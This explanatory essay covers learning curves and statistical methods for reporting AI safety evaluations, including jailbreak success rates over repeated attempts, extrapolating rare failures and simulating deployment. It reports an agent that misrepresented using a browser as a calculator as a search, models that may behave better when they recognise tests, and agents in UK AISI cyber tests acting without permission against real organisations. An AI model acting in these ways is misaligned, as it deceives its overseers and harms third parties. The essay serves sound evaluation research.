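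Perlich and Provost (2002), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression for Learning Rankings*, cite an earlier single-score comparison on 32 datasets in which logistic regression had a 7% lower average error rate than C4.5, a decision-tree program. From the learning curves, Perlich and colleagues instead concluded that logistic regression does not generally outperform trees.

The shares of 42% and 47% are rates for pairs in which one method is simpler than the other, where a crossing is most likely, so I would not read them as the chance that any two methods cross. Some crossings may also be missing because the datasets were too small to reach them. Viering and Loog mention two papers that suggest curves don't cross. They doubt the first because its datasets may also have been too small. The second concerns deep learning, and they say only that it may have exceptions nobody yet understands.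 The evidence for crossings is therefore strongest for small classifiers and much weaker for the neural networks that most AI evaluations now test.

When learning curves cross, they can mislead automatic methods as well as readers. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) used *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for 28 algorithms on 265 datasets, to test successive halving, a common shortcut that trains every candidate on a little data, drops the worst, gives the survivors more data and repeats. It almost always selected the best or second-best algorithm from a group of five whose curves rarely cross. It did so less often with five whose curves cross frequently, because it can discard an algorithm that starts slowly but would later overtake the rest.

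Researchers sometimes reduce the learning curve to one number, the area under the curve, by averaging performance over several training-set sizes. The result depends on the sizes they choose. Averaged over 25, 100 and 400 examples, method A has a lower error than method B (15.8% against 16.7%), but adding a fourth point at 1,600 examples gives B the lower average (14.4% against 14.7%). Viering and Loog object that the measure treats every chosen size as equally likely, which hardly matches anyone's situation.

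### Power laws and their limits

If learning curves had a known shape, a researcher could measure the cheap part and calculate the rest. The leading candidate is a power law with a floor:

$$\bar{R}_m = a\,m^{-b} + c$$

Here $c$ is the error that remains with unlimited data, and $b$ determines how fast the rest disappears. Both invented methods have $b = 0.5$, so halving the removable part of the error takes four times as many examples. Viering and Loog cite a study by Hestness and colleagues that found values of $b$ between 0.07 and 0.35 for neural networks in translation, language modelling, images and speech. Halving the removable error takes about seven times the data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times at 0.07, so a small mistake in estimating $b$ can make a budget badly wrong.

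A power law fitted best in several studies of decision trees and machine translation. In another study, of C4.5 on 121 datasets, an exponential curve had the lowest error in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13, though the error was measured only on points already observed. In neural-network studies, performance has followed power laws over several orders of magnitude of data, but Viering and Loog complain that these studies rarely test another formula or measure the quality of the fit. They conclude that power laws are only a good candidate.

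Theory gives no reason to expect one universal shape. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it fails only when all $m$ training examples come from the wrong class, which has probability $2^{-m}$, or 0.1% at $m = 10$. That is an exponential curve. In a textbook problem where the classes overlap, the same classifier has an expected error of

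$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{3m+5}{2(m+1)(m+2)(m+3)}$$

which is 34.4% at $m = 10$ and approaches one third as a power law. The learner is identical in both cases and only the problem has changed.

Forecasts from fitted curves have also been disappointing in practice. Yan and colleagues note that existing formulas often pick the eventual winner no better than the simple rule of choosing whichever method is ahead at the largest training set size measured so far.

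The best-known learning curves in AI are the scaling laws for pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text. They relate the model's loss to the number of tokens in that text. Viering and Loog report that an influential study by Kaplan and colleagues found a power law only when model size and computation grew along with the data. Each point on such a curve therefore belongs to a different model, chosen to suit its amount of text. A developer can use the curve to plan the next model, but a customer can learn much less from it about how a finished model will respond to the customer's own 500 examples.

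### More data, worse results

More data can make a learner worse, although most researchers expect it to help or at least do no harm. Suppose a forecaster predicts flips of a fair coin, starting with a prior that treats every possible bias as equally likely. Before seeing any flips, it gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and its expected loss is 1 bit per flip, the lowest possible for a fair coin. After one flip, the standard update raises the probability of whichever side came up to 2/3, which increases the expected loss to 1.085 bits. The expected loss then falls back toward 1 bit as the forecaster sees more flips.

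Real learners show more persistent versions of the problem, called peaking and dipping. In peaking, the error falls, rises to a maximum and falls again. Certain linear classifiers do this when $m$ is close to the number of input features, because they then divide by estimates of many small quantities, and tiny errors in those estimates become large errors in the prediction. In deep networks, peaking is better known as double descent. In dipping, the error rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. This happens when no rule available to the learner is fully correct and the learner optimises something other than the score used to judge it, so more data bring it closer to the wrong rule.

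Yan and colleagues measured how common such curves are. They trained each algorithm 25 times at each size, with eight sizes per doubling of $m$, then searched every pair of sizes for the largest rise in error and tested whether that rise was statistically significant. With 50 sizes there are 1,225 pairs, so their correction for multiple comparisons lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.004%. On 72 carefully selected datasets, 11.1% of the curves got significantly worse somewhere, and 7.1% dipped, ending with significantly higher error than at an earlier size. The paper's total of 14.3% also includes curves that violate diminishing returns, for example by improving suddenly after a plateau. The corresponding total in the previous version of the database, which measured fewer sizes, was 8.1%.

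A few algorithms produce most of the irregular curves. The table gives the share of curves with either kind of irregularity for some familiar algorithms on the full set of 265 datasets. The overall share on those datasets was 14.4%.

| Algorithm | Share of irregular curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Small neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
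| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Scaling every input to the same mean and spread largely fixed the neural networks' irregular curves, while scaling to a common range did not always help. Neither method made much difference to most of the other algorithms. Yan and colleagues used default hyperparameters throughout because the database had already taken 600,000 hours of processor time, so it is unclear whether tuning would remove the irregular curves. They also accept that up to 5% of curves could be false alarms. The real rate might be higher, because their test treats the 25 repeats as independent although all of them draw on the same dataset. The result shows that deterioration occurs outside toy problems, but because every dataset was tabular, it can't be used to estimate how often deterioration occurs in language models.

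When additional training data makes a model worse, a developer can often avoid the harm once someone has measured it. Viering and Loog describe a procedure that retrains a model as data arrive and replaces the old model only if the new one does significantly better on separate validation data. A single score at the largest available $m$ would not show that this precaution was needed.

### Fixing the performance and counting the data

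Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, use the same plot to measure a different quantity. They compare representations by training a small predictor, or probe, on top of each one. Because labels cost money, they argue that the best representation is the one from which a probe learns the task most efficiently. They therefore propose fixing a level of performance and reporting how much data the probe needs to reach it.

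They call the plot a loss-data curve. The horizontal axis is $m$, and the vertical axis is $L(m)$, the expected loss of a probe trained on $m$ examples. The loss depends on the probe's confidence as well as its correctness. If the probe gives probability $p$ to the right label, the loss is $-\log p$, which is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The loss is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

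Several existing measures correspond to points on this curve. Validation accuracy, the score of a probe on held-out data, corresponds to the curve's height at one value of $m$, with loss in place of accuracy. Mutual information, a measure of how much a representation reveals about the labels in principle, corresponds to the height at infinite $m$ and ignores how hard the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted message can have high mutual information with the enemy's plan but be of little use to anyone who can't break the code.

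Description length is an area, and the reason takes a few steps. Suppose that Alice has $m$ labelled examples and Bob has the same examples without labels. They start with identical copies of an untrained probe. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. For each example, both run the probe on the input, and Alice encodes the true label using the probabilities it assigns, which costs $-\log_2 p$ bits with an ideal code. A label that the probe expected is cheap to send and a surprising one is expensive. Bob decodes the label, both update their probes in the same way, and they move on to the next example. The total cost is the sum of the losses along the way:

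$$\text{description length} = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} L(i)$$

This is the area under the loss-data curve from 0 to $m$. (Whitney and colleagues number the terms from 1 to $m$, which shifts the sum by one step.)

Both the slice and the area depend on where the researcher stops. Whitney and colleagues replace them with two measures that start from a target loss $\varepsilon$. The first, $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the smallest number of training examples that reaches the target:

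$$\varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{m : L(m) \le \varepsilon\}$$

On the plot it is a horizontal slice. The second, surplus description length, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\; L(i)-\varepsilon\right)$$

The surplus counts the extra bits that Alice sends because her probe is still learning, compared with a fixed predictor that already has loss $\varepsilon$. Two methods can have the same sample complexity but different surpluses. If we treat error rates as losses, methods A and B from the crossing example both need 100 examples to reach 15%, so their sample complexity is the same. But B's excess over 15% is twice A's at every smaller training set size, so its surplus is also twice A's.

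If labels are partly random, each one takes some bits to send even after the probe has learned all it can, so ordinary description length grows without limit as labels are added. Subtracting a baseline can solve this. Whitney and colleagues say that the total stays bounded when the baseline is the lowest possible loss, but that holds only if the excess loss shrinks fast enough. B's excess over its floor is $1/\sqrt{m}$, and those terms add up to infinity, as they would for any power law with an exponent of 1 or less. Setting the baseline slightly above the floor keeps the total finite.

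### Parity, digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues illustrate the case against fixed dataset sizes with an artificial task. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits. A hidden pattern selects some of the positions, and the label is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One representation of the input is its correct label, flipped with probability $\alpha$. The other is the raw string.

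When $d = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a probe on the noisy label can repeat it and be right 90% of the time, but more data cannot improve on that. A probe on the raw string has 50 unknowns, one for each position, and each labelled example gives one equation. With 30 examples, it has too few equations to find the pattern and does little better than guessing. With 50 independent equations, Gaussian elimination recovers the pattern exactly. The chance that 60 random examples give fewer than 50 independent equations is below 1 in 1,000. Validation accuracy is therefore higher for the noisy label at 30 examples and for the raw string at 60.

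Their first experiment with real data used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. It compared three representations: features from a network pretrained on the CIFAR-10 image set, the raw pixels, and features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the digit images and reconstruct them. Losses and lengths below are in nats, and the target loss is 0.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% on the correct digit.

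| Measure | Data used | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length | 60 | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss | 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length | 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity | 31,936 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |
| Surplus description length | 31,936 | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |

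With 60 examples, both older measures rank the autoencoder first. With 31,936, both rank the CIFAR-10 network first, but the pixels come second on loss and the autoencoder comes second on description length, because its probe learned quickly from the first examples. At 60 examples the new measures give only lower bounds, since no probe has reached the target. This is an advantage because a researcher learns that the data are insufficient instead of choosing a winner too early.

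The second experiment compared layers of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to find the best one for identifying parts of speech. Description length favoured the lowest layer with 461 examples and the middle layer with 474,838. In the paper's table for ELMo, the middle layer had the lowest validation loss at both sizes, although Whitney and colleagues say that the choice based on validation performance also changed with the size of the data. Only the order of the other two layers changed. The middle layer's lead at 461 examples was only 0.01, and the table gives no standard errors. At the larger size, the middle layer needed 237,967 examples to reach the target and the top layer needed all 474,838, while the lowest layer never reached it.

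### The threshold has the same problem

Whitney and colleagues are right that once the probe has reached the target, collecting more data doesn't change the sample complexity or the surplus. But if two curves cross, the ranking can still depend on $\varepsilon$, just as it depended on $m$.

| Target error | Examples needed by A | Examples needed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 45 |
| 15% | 100 | 100 |
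| 12% | 625 | 205 |
| 8% | never | 1,112 |

The better representation in the parity task also depends on the target. For 85% accuracy it is the noisy label, since a probe needs only enough examples to learn to use it. A probe on the noisy label can never reach 95%, while one on the raw string needs a little over 50 examples. The ranking on MNIST also reverses when the target loss is 0.7 instead of 0.1. The autoencoder reaches 0.7 by 60 examples, when the CIFAR-10 network's loss is 0.88.

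The proposal replaces a choice that researchers often make by accident, the size of the dataset, with one they have to defend, the performance target. A dataset may have 60 examples only because someone stopped labelling at 60. The target can be based on what the system is for. For example, Whitney and colleagues describe an object detector that needs to be right on 80% of video frames, which sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 if the loss is the error rate.

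Their advice for research benchmarks is less satisfying. When no application supplies a target, they suggest training a large model on the raw form of the full dataset and using its validation loss as $\varepsilon$. This ensures that the target is achievable, but a larger dataset would usually give a lower loss and therefore a stricter target, so the result still depends on the number of examples. Reporting the data needed at several targets would avoid choosing one arbitrarily, though this would amount to a learning curve with its axes swapped.

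Both kinds of report depend on the learning algorithm as well as the representation or dataset, because different algorithms have different curves. In the parity task, the raw string performs best at 60 examples only because the learner uses Gaussian elimination, and another learner might need far more data. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest combining results from several algorithms. Their estimates also assume that performance never gets worse with more data. If performance reaches the target and later falls below it, sample complexity reflects only the first success. The curves in LCDB 1.1 show that this assumption is usually safe for decision trees but much less safe for some other learners.

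### Information learned from a finite dataset

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt the surplus measure to fine-tuning, where data are limited and nobody knows the best loss that a model could reach. They subtract the loss that the trained model actually achieves on test data:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{description length} - m \times L_{\text{test}}$$

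If fine-tuning on 1,000 examples has a description length of 600 bits and the final model has a test loss of 0.4 bits per example, the excess is $600 - 1{,}000 \times 0.4 = 200$ bits. A researcher can compute this from the training log and an ordinary test. On the loss-data plot, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line through the curve's end point.

Without a target, the measure depends on $m$ again. For a loss curve with B's shape, the excess is about 9 units at 100 examples and 99 at 10,000. The measure also can't rank systems by quality. If the labels are random, the model learns nothing that carries over to new cases, so the expected excess is zero. A model that has already mastered the task gains nothing from training, so its excess is close to zero too. Readers need the final score as well to tell these two cases apart.

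Donoway and colleagues use the measure to study whether a model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because its instructions haven't brought out an ability it already has. A single score can't answer this, because the model's score before fine-tuning can be identical in both cases. They call fine-tuning "elicitation" when it brings out an existing ability and "teaching" when it adds a new one. One reason elicitation can need so little data is that a prompt may not make clear what the user wants. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one solved example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted.

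*Bits That Count* (2026) applies excess description length to several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) sets a performance level, as Whitney and colleagues do, but counts the trained parameters needed to reach it instead of the data. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap it measured.

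This matters for safety evaluations because a model that scores near zero on a dangerous task is more dangerous if one training example would raise its score than if it would take 100,000. An error bar around the initial score can't distinguish these cases, but even a short learning curve with only a few points would help, since a large jump in the first few dozen examples is a warning. The jump could partly come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

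### When one size is enough

A curve is unnecessary if only one value of $m$ matters. Suppose that a hospital has 400 labelled scans, can't obtain more, and wants to choose between two classifiers. It can compare their scores after training each on as many of those scans as it can spare from testing. That the ranking would reverse at 4,000 scans is irrelevant to its choice. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that validation accuracy may be the right measure for a fixed dataset, and mutual information for unlimited free data.

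The same reasoning covers much of the everyday evaluation of language models. Someone choosing between two finished chatbots, with no plans to fine-tune either, needs each model's score and its uncertainty. (Adding examples to the prompt raises a similar question about $s$, but no training takes place.) Miller's methods also apply when a curve is needed, because each point on it is an average score on a finite set of test questions. Near a crossing, the differences are small, so comparing the models there takes many test questions. In the invented example, A and B differ by about half a point at both 81 and 121 training examples.

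The training data are fixed, though, only if nobody else can add to them. A developer that releases a model's weights or sells access to fine-tuning can't control how many examples its users will train on, so a score measured without fine-tuning applies only to users who don't fine-tune the model.

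## The case for reporting safety results against attempts and uses

Each use of a released model is another chance of failure, and the number of uses keeps growing even if the developer never retrains the model. For most purposes this doesn't matter. A chatbot that gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong is equally good whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million, because each user cares only about their own answers. But Anthropic argues that tests before release become much less useful when a single failure could do serious damage, since enough attempts will eventually produce a failure that the tests missed.

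An average also gives every failure the same weight. In their comments on the NIST draft, the researchers at Princeton University point out that an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database both count as one failed task. They ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the mean.

### From a failure rate to the chance of any failure

The formula for repeated attempts carries over to deployment. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, all $N$ uses go well with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one failure is

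$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For small $p$ this is very close to $1-e^{-Np}$, so it depends almost entirely on $Np$, the expected number of failures. Here are the values for a failure rate of one in a million.

| Uses ($N$) | Expected failures ($Np$) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. In a footnote, the chance of at least one failure is given as $Np$, which is 1. The model would average one failure a day, but about 37% of days would have none. The average number of failures and the chance of at least one agree only when $Np$ is well below 1.

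The formula assumes independence, but real failures often share a cause. Suppose a faulty update goes out on one day in 1,000 and makes every use that day fail, for an average failure rate of 0.1%. At 1,000 uses a day, independent failures at that rate would affect 63% of days, while the faulty update affects only 0.1% of days but harms 1,000 users on each. The expected number of failures, $Np$, is the same in both cases, and the chance of at least one failure can never exceed it, however the failures cluster. $Np$ is therefore safer to report when nobody knows how uses depend on each other.

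An attacker who learns from each attempt creates the opposite problem. Later attempts succeed more often than the first, so a rate measured on first attempts is too low for both calculations.

### The same average with different curves

Trying one prompt many times can give very different results from using many different prompts. Suppose two models have the same average failure rate of 0.1%. Model A has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, whatever the prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others. Someone picks a prompt at random and tries it $K$ times.

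| Attempts at one prompt ($K$) | Chance of a harmful answer from A | Chance of a harmful answer from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

A persistent user can get a harmful answer to almost any question out of model A. With model B, persistence achieves nothing.

If $N$ users each send a prompt drawn independently from the same population, the difference between the models disappears. Each use has a 0.1% chance of failure with either model, so the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.999^N$ for both. The average failure rate therefore determines the curve over uses, but not the curve over attempts. Variation between prompts can only lower the curve over attempts compared with putting the average into the formula, because $1-(1-p)^K$ rises more slowly as $p$ grows.

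Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to each of five openly available models with safety training. They tried each request once at temperature zero, then 10,000 times at temperature one.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
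| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On a single attempt, the larger Llama model and Qwen each failed on 5 requests, and Phi-4 failed on 3, so the test barely separates them. After 10,000 attempts, the gaps are large. Rankings can also reverse with more attempts, as they do on learning curves. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 attempts.

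The last column depends heavily on the accuracy of the judge, a language model that classified the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would be counted as having a harmful answer even if the tested model had never given one. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, so false alarms were probably much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, an error rate that would hardly affect an average can account for most of the requests counted as having at least one harmful answer.

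An attempt curve for fixed wording also doesn't measure the risk when people rephrase their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that Qwen would give a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rewrites.

### Estimating the curve from a few attempts

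Few evaluators can make 10,000 attempts per question. Suppose an evaluator makes $K$ attempts at a question, sees $c$ successes, and wants to estimate pass@k for some $k$ no larger than $K$. (In a test of safeguards, a "success" is an attack that worked.) The obvious estimate, $1-(1-c/K)^k$, uses $c/K$ as the probability of success and is too low on average.

The estimator that Chen and colleagues used for Codex avoids the bias. Imagine drawing $k$ of the $K$ recorded attempts at random, without replacement. There are $\binom{K}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{K-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so the share with at least one success is

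$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{K-c}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

With $K=10$, $c=3$ and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to draw 5 of the 10 attempts, and 21 of them contain no success. The estimate is therefore $1-21/252 = 0.917$, compared with 0.832 from the obvious formula. It is unbiased because any $k$ of the recorded attempts are $k$ independent attempts, so each group of $k$ has at least one success with exactly the probability the evaluator wants to estimate.

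If the true success rate is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832. Over many sets of ten attempts at that rate, the unbiased estimator averages 0.832, while the obvious formula averages 0.760. The obvious formula can look better in this example because it gives exactly 0.832 when $c=3$, but $c$ varies from one set to the next.

For some purposes every attempt has to succeed. A safeguard that must hold five times is an example, and so is an agent that issues refunds without supervision. The estimator for success on all $k$ attempts, often written pass^k, counts the draws that contain only successes:

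$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

If a safeguard held in 9 of 10 attempts, the estimated chance that it holds five times in a row is $126/252 = 0.5$. The simpler formula, $0.9^5$, gives 0.59 and overestimates the chance on average. Subtracting the estimate from one gives the estimated chance of at least one breach in five attempts, so a safety report can use either form.

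Evaluators should apply these formulas to each question and then average the results. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is 50%. Pooling all the attempts first would give a success rate of 0.5 and a pass@5 of 97%. Neither estimator works for $k>K$, so ten attempts per question aren't enough to estimate pass@100.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which had to choose one of their own attempts consistently scored below pass@k, because they couldn't reliably recognise a correct one. The same problem affects some safety results, since a person seeking dangerous technical information may be unable to tell the one correct answer from many wrong ones. When a failure does its damage directly, as when an agent deletes a file, no one has to pick out the right attempt, so the "at least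 once" measure needs no discount.

### What a test with no failures shows

Many safety tests end with no failures. The usual standard error is then zero, which would imply certainty. A better approach is to find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with zero failures.

With a failure rate of $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

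$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%, which would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

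The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 prompts. If the model behaves like model B, where some prompts always fail and others never do, the repeats add no information. The evaluator then has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

### Forecasting failures that the test never produced

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a test with no failures by estimating how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer. A prompt that does so 2% of the time will usually pass a normal test, which tries it only once. They then extrapolate from the highest estimates.

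Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

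For example, suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.03%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1.8%. The values of $-\ln p$ are then 8 and 4. On the straight line, this value halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so it is 2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of 13.5% and 36.8%. The developer would expect 100,000 uses to include a prompt that fails more than a third of the time, although the worst prompt in the test failed about 2% of the time.

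The line also supplies the unobserved part of the distribution for a forecast of the overall risk. If use $i$ has failure probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of overall risk that used 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20.

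Those factors are less alarming than they sound because most of these experiments tracked the probability of one exact sentence, which is tiny even when a model is quite likely to say something equivalent. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and 75% of them were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

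Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses means extrapolating by six. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking would require the large test that the method is supposed to replace.

The forecast can fail even over a much shorter extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only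 eight times as large as the test set. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in the type of prompt can't explain the low forecasts.

They trace the error to three causes. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is that the points may not follow a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their artificial tasks, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. They designed that task to make the forecast fail, but the WildChat prompts occurred naturally.

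Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts with a related method, but their test was easier. They used 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the other 70%, an extrapolation by a factor of little more than two. They also split the rewrites at random, and because each request had 25 rewrites, nearly every request had versions in both sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecast, until its riskiest prompts follow the line the forecast assumes. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 3.2 on WildChat with a gentler version of the training. They acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

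### Measuring rare failures directly

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures common and then correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer $x$, let $Q(x)$ be the same probability for the unsafe version, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After $K$ samples from the unsafe version, the estimated failure probability of the real model is

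$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Suppose that 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that it is 2,000 times as likely as the real model to give each of them. Each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is $100/2{,}000/500$, or 0.01%. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

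Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) reports a thirtyfold reduction in rollouts on a small Qwen model, using a similar idea. In earlier work on small models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

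Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, using only the model's answers. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 30% of those produce an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3\%$. At each stage the method generates new prompts near the ones that got furthest, so it doesn't rely on finding a 0.3% event by chance. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models gave excessively long answers. But the prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially with the construction. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

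### Prompts that resemble real use

An evaluator can multiply a failure rate by $N$ only if the test prompts resemble those that real users send. Prompts in safety tests usually don't, because test designers choose ones that are likely to cause trouble. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to test a model on more realistic prompts. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that contained misbehavior as their forecast for deployment.

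Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, but they did better on the misbehaviours whose rates had changed most. The largest error concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 17 cases per million replies, and the actual rate was 352. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from the choice of conversations.

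Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, which matters if it behaves better during recognised tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

Simulations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, and by the formula, the chance of missing it is 90%. Outside evaluators also have no access to a company's recent conversations. With WildChat as a substitute, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

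These results affect how to read a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's system cards give results on "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. A failure rate on such prompts can't be multiplied by $N$. It also didn't reliably predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in system cards and check them after release.

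A forecast per use is still a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose the prompt and try again. For that risk, a system card should report the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and state whether the attempts repeated one prompt or varied it.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Even a simple count of failures depends on what the evaluator counts. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on cyber-security challenges and found that some had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. It recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

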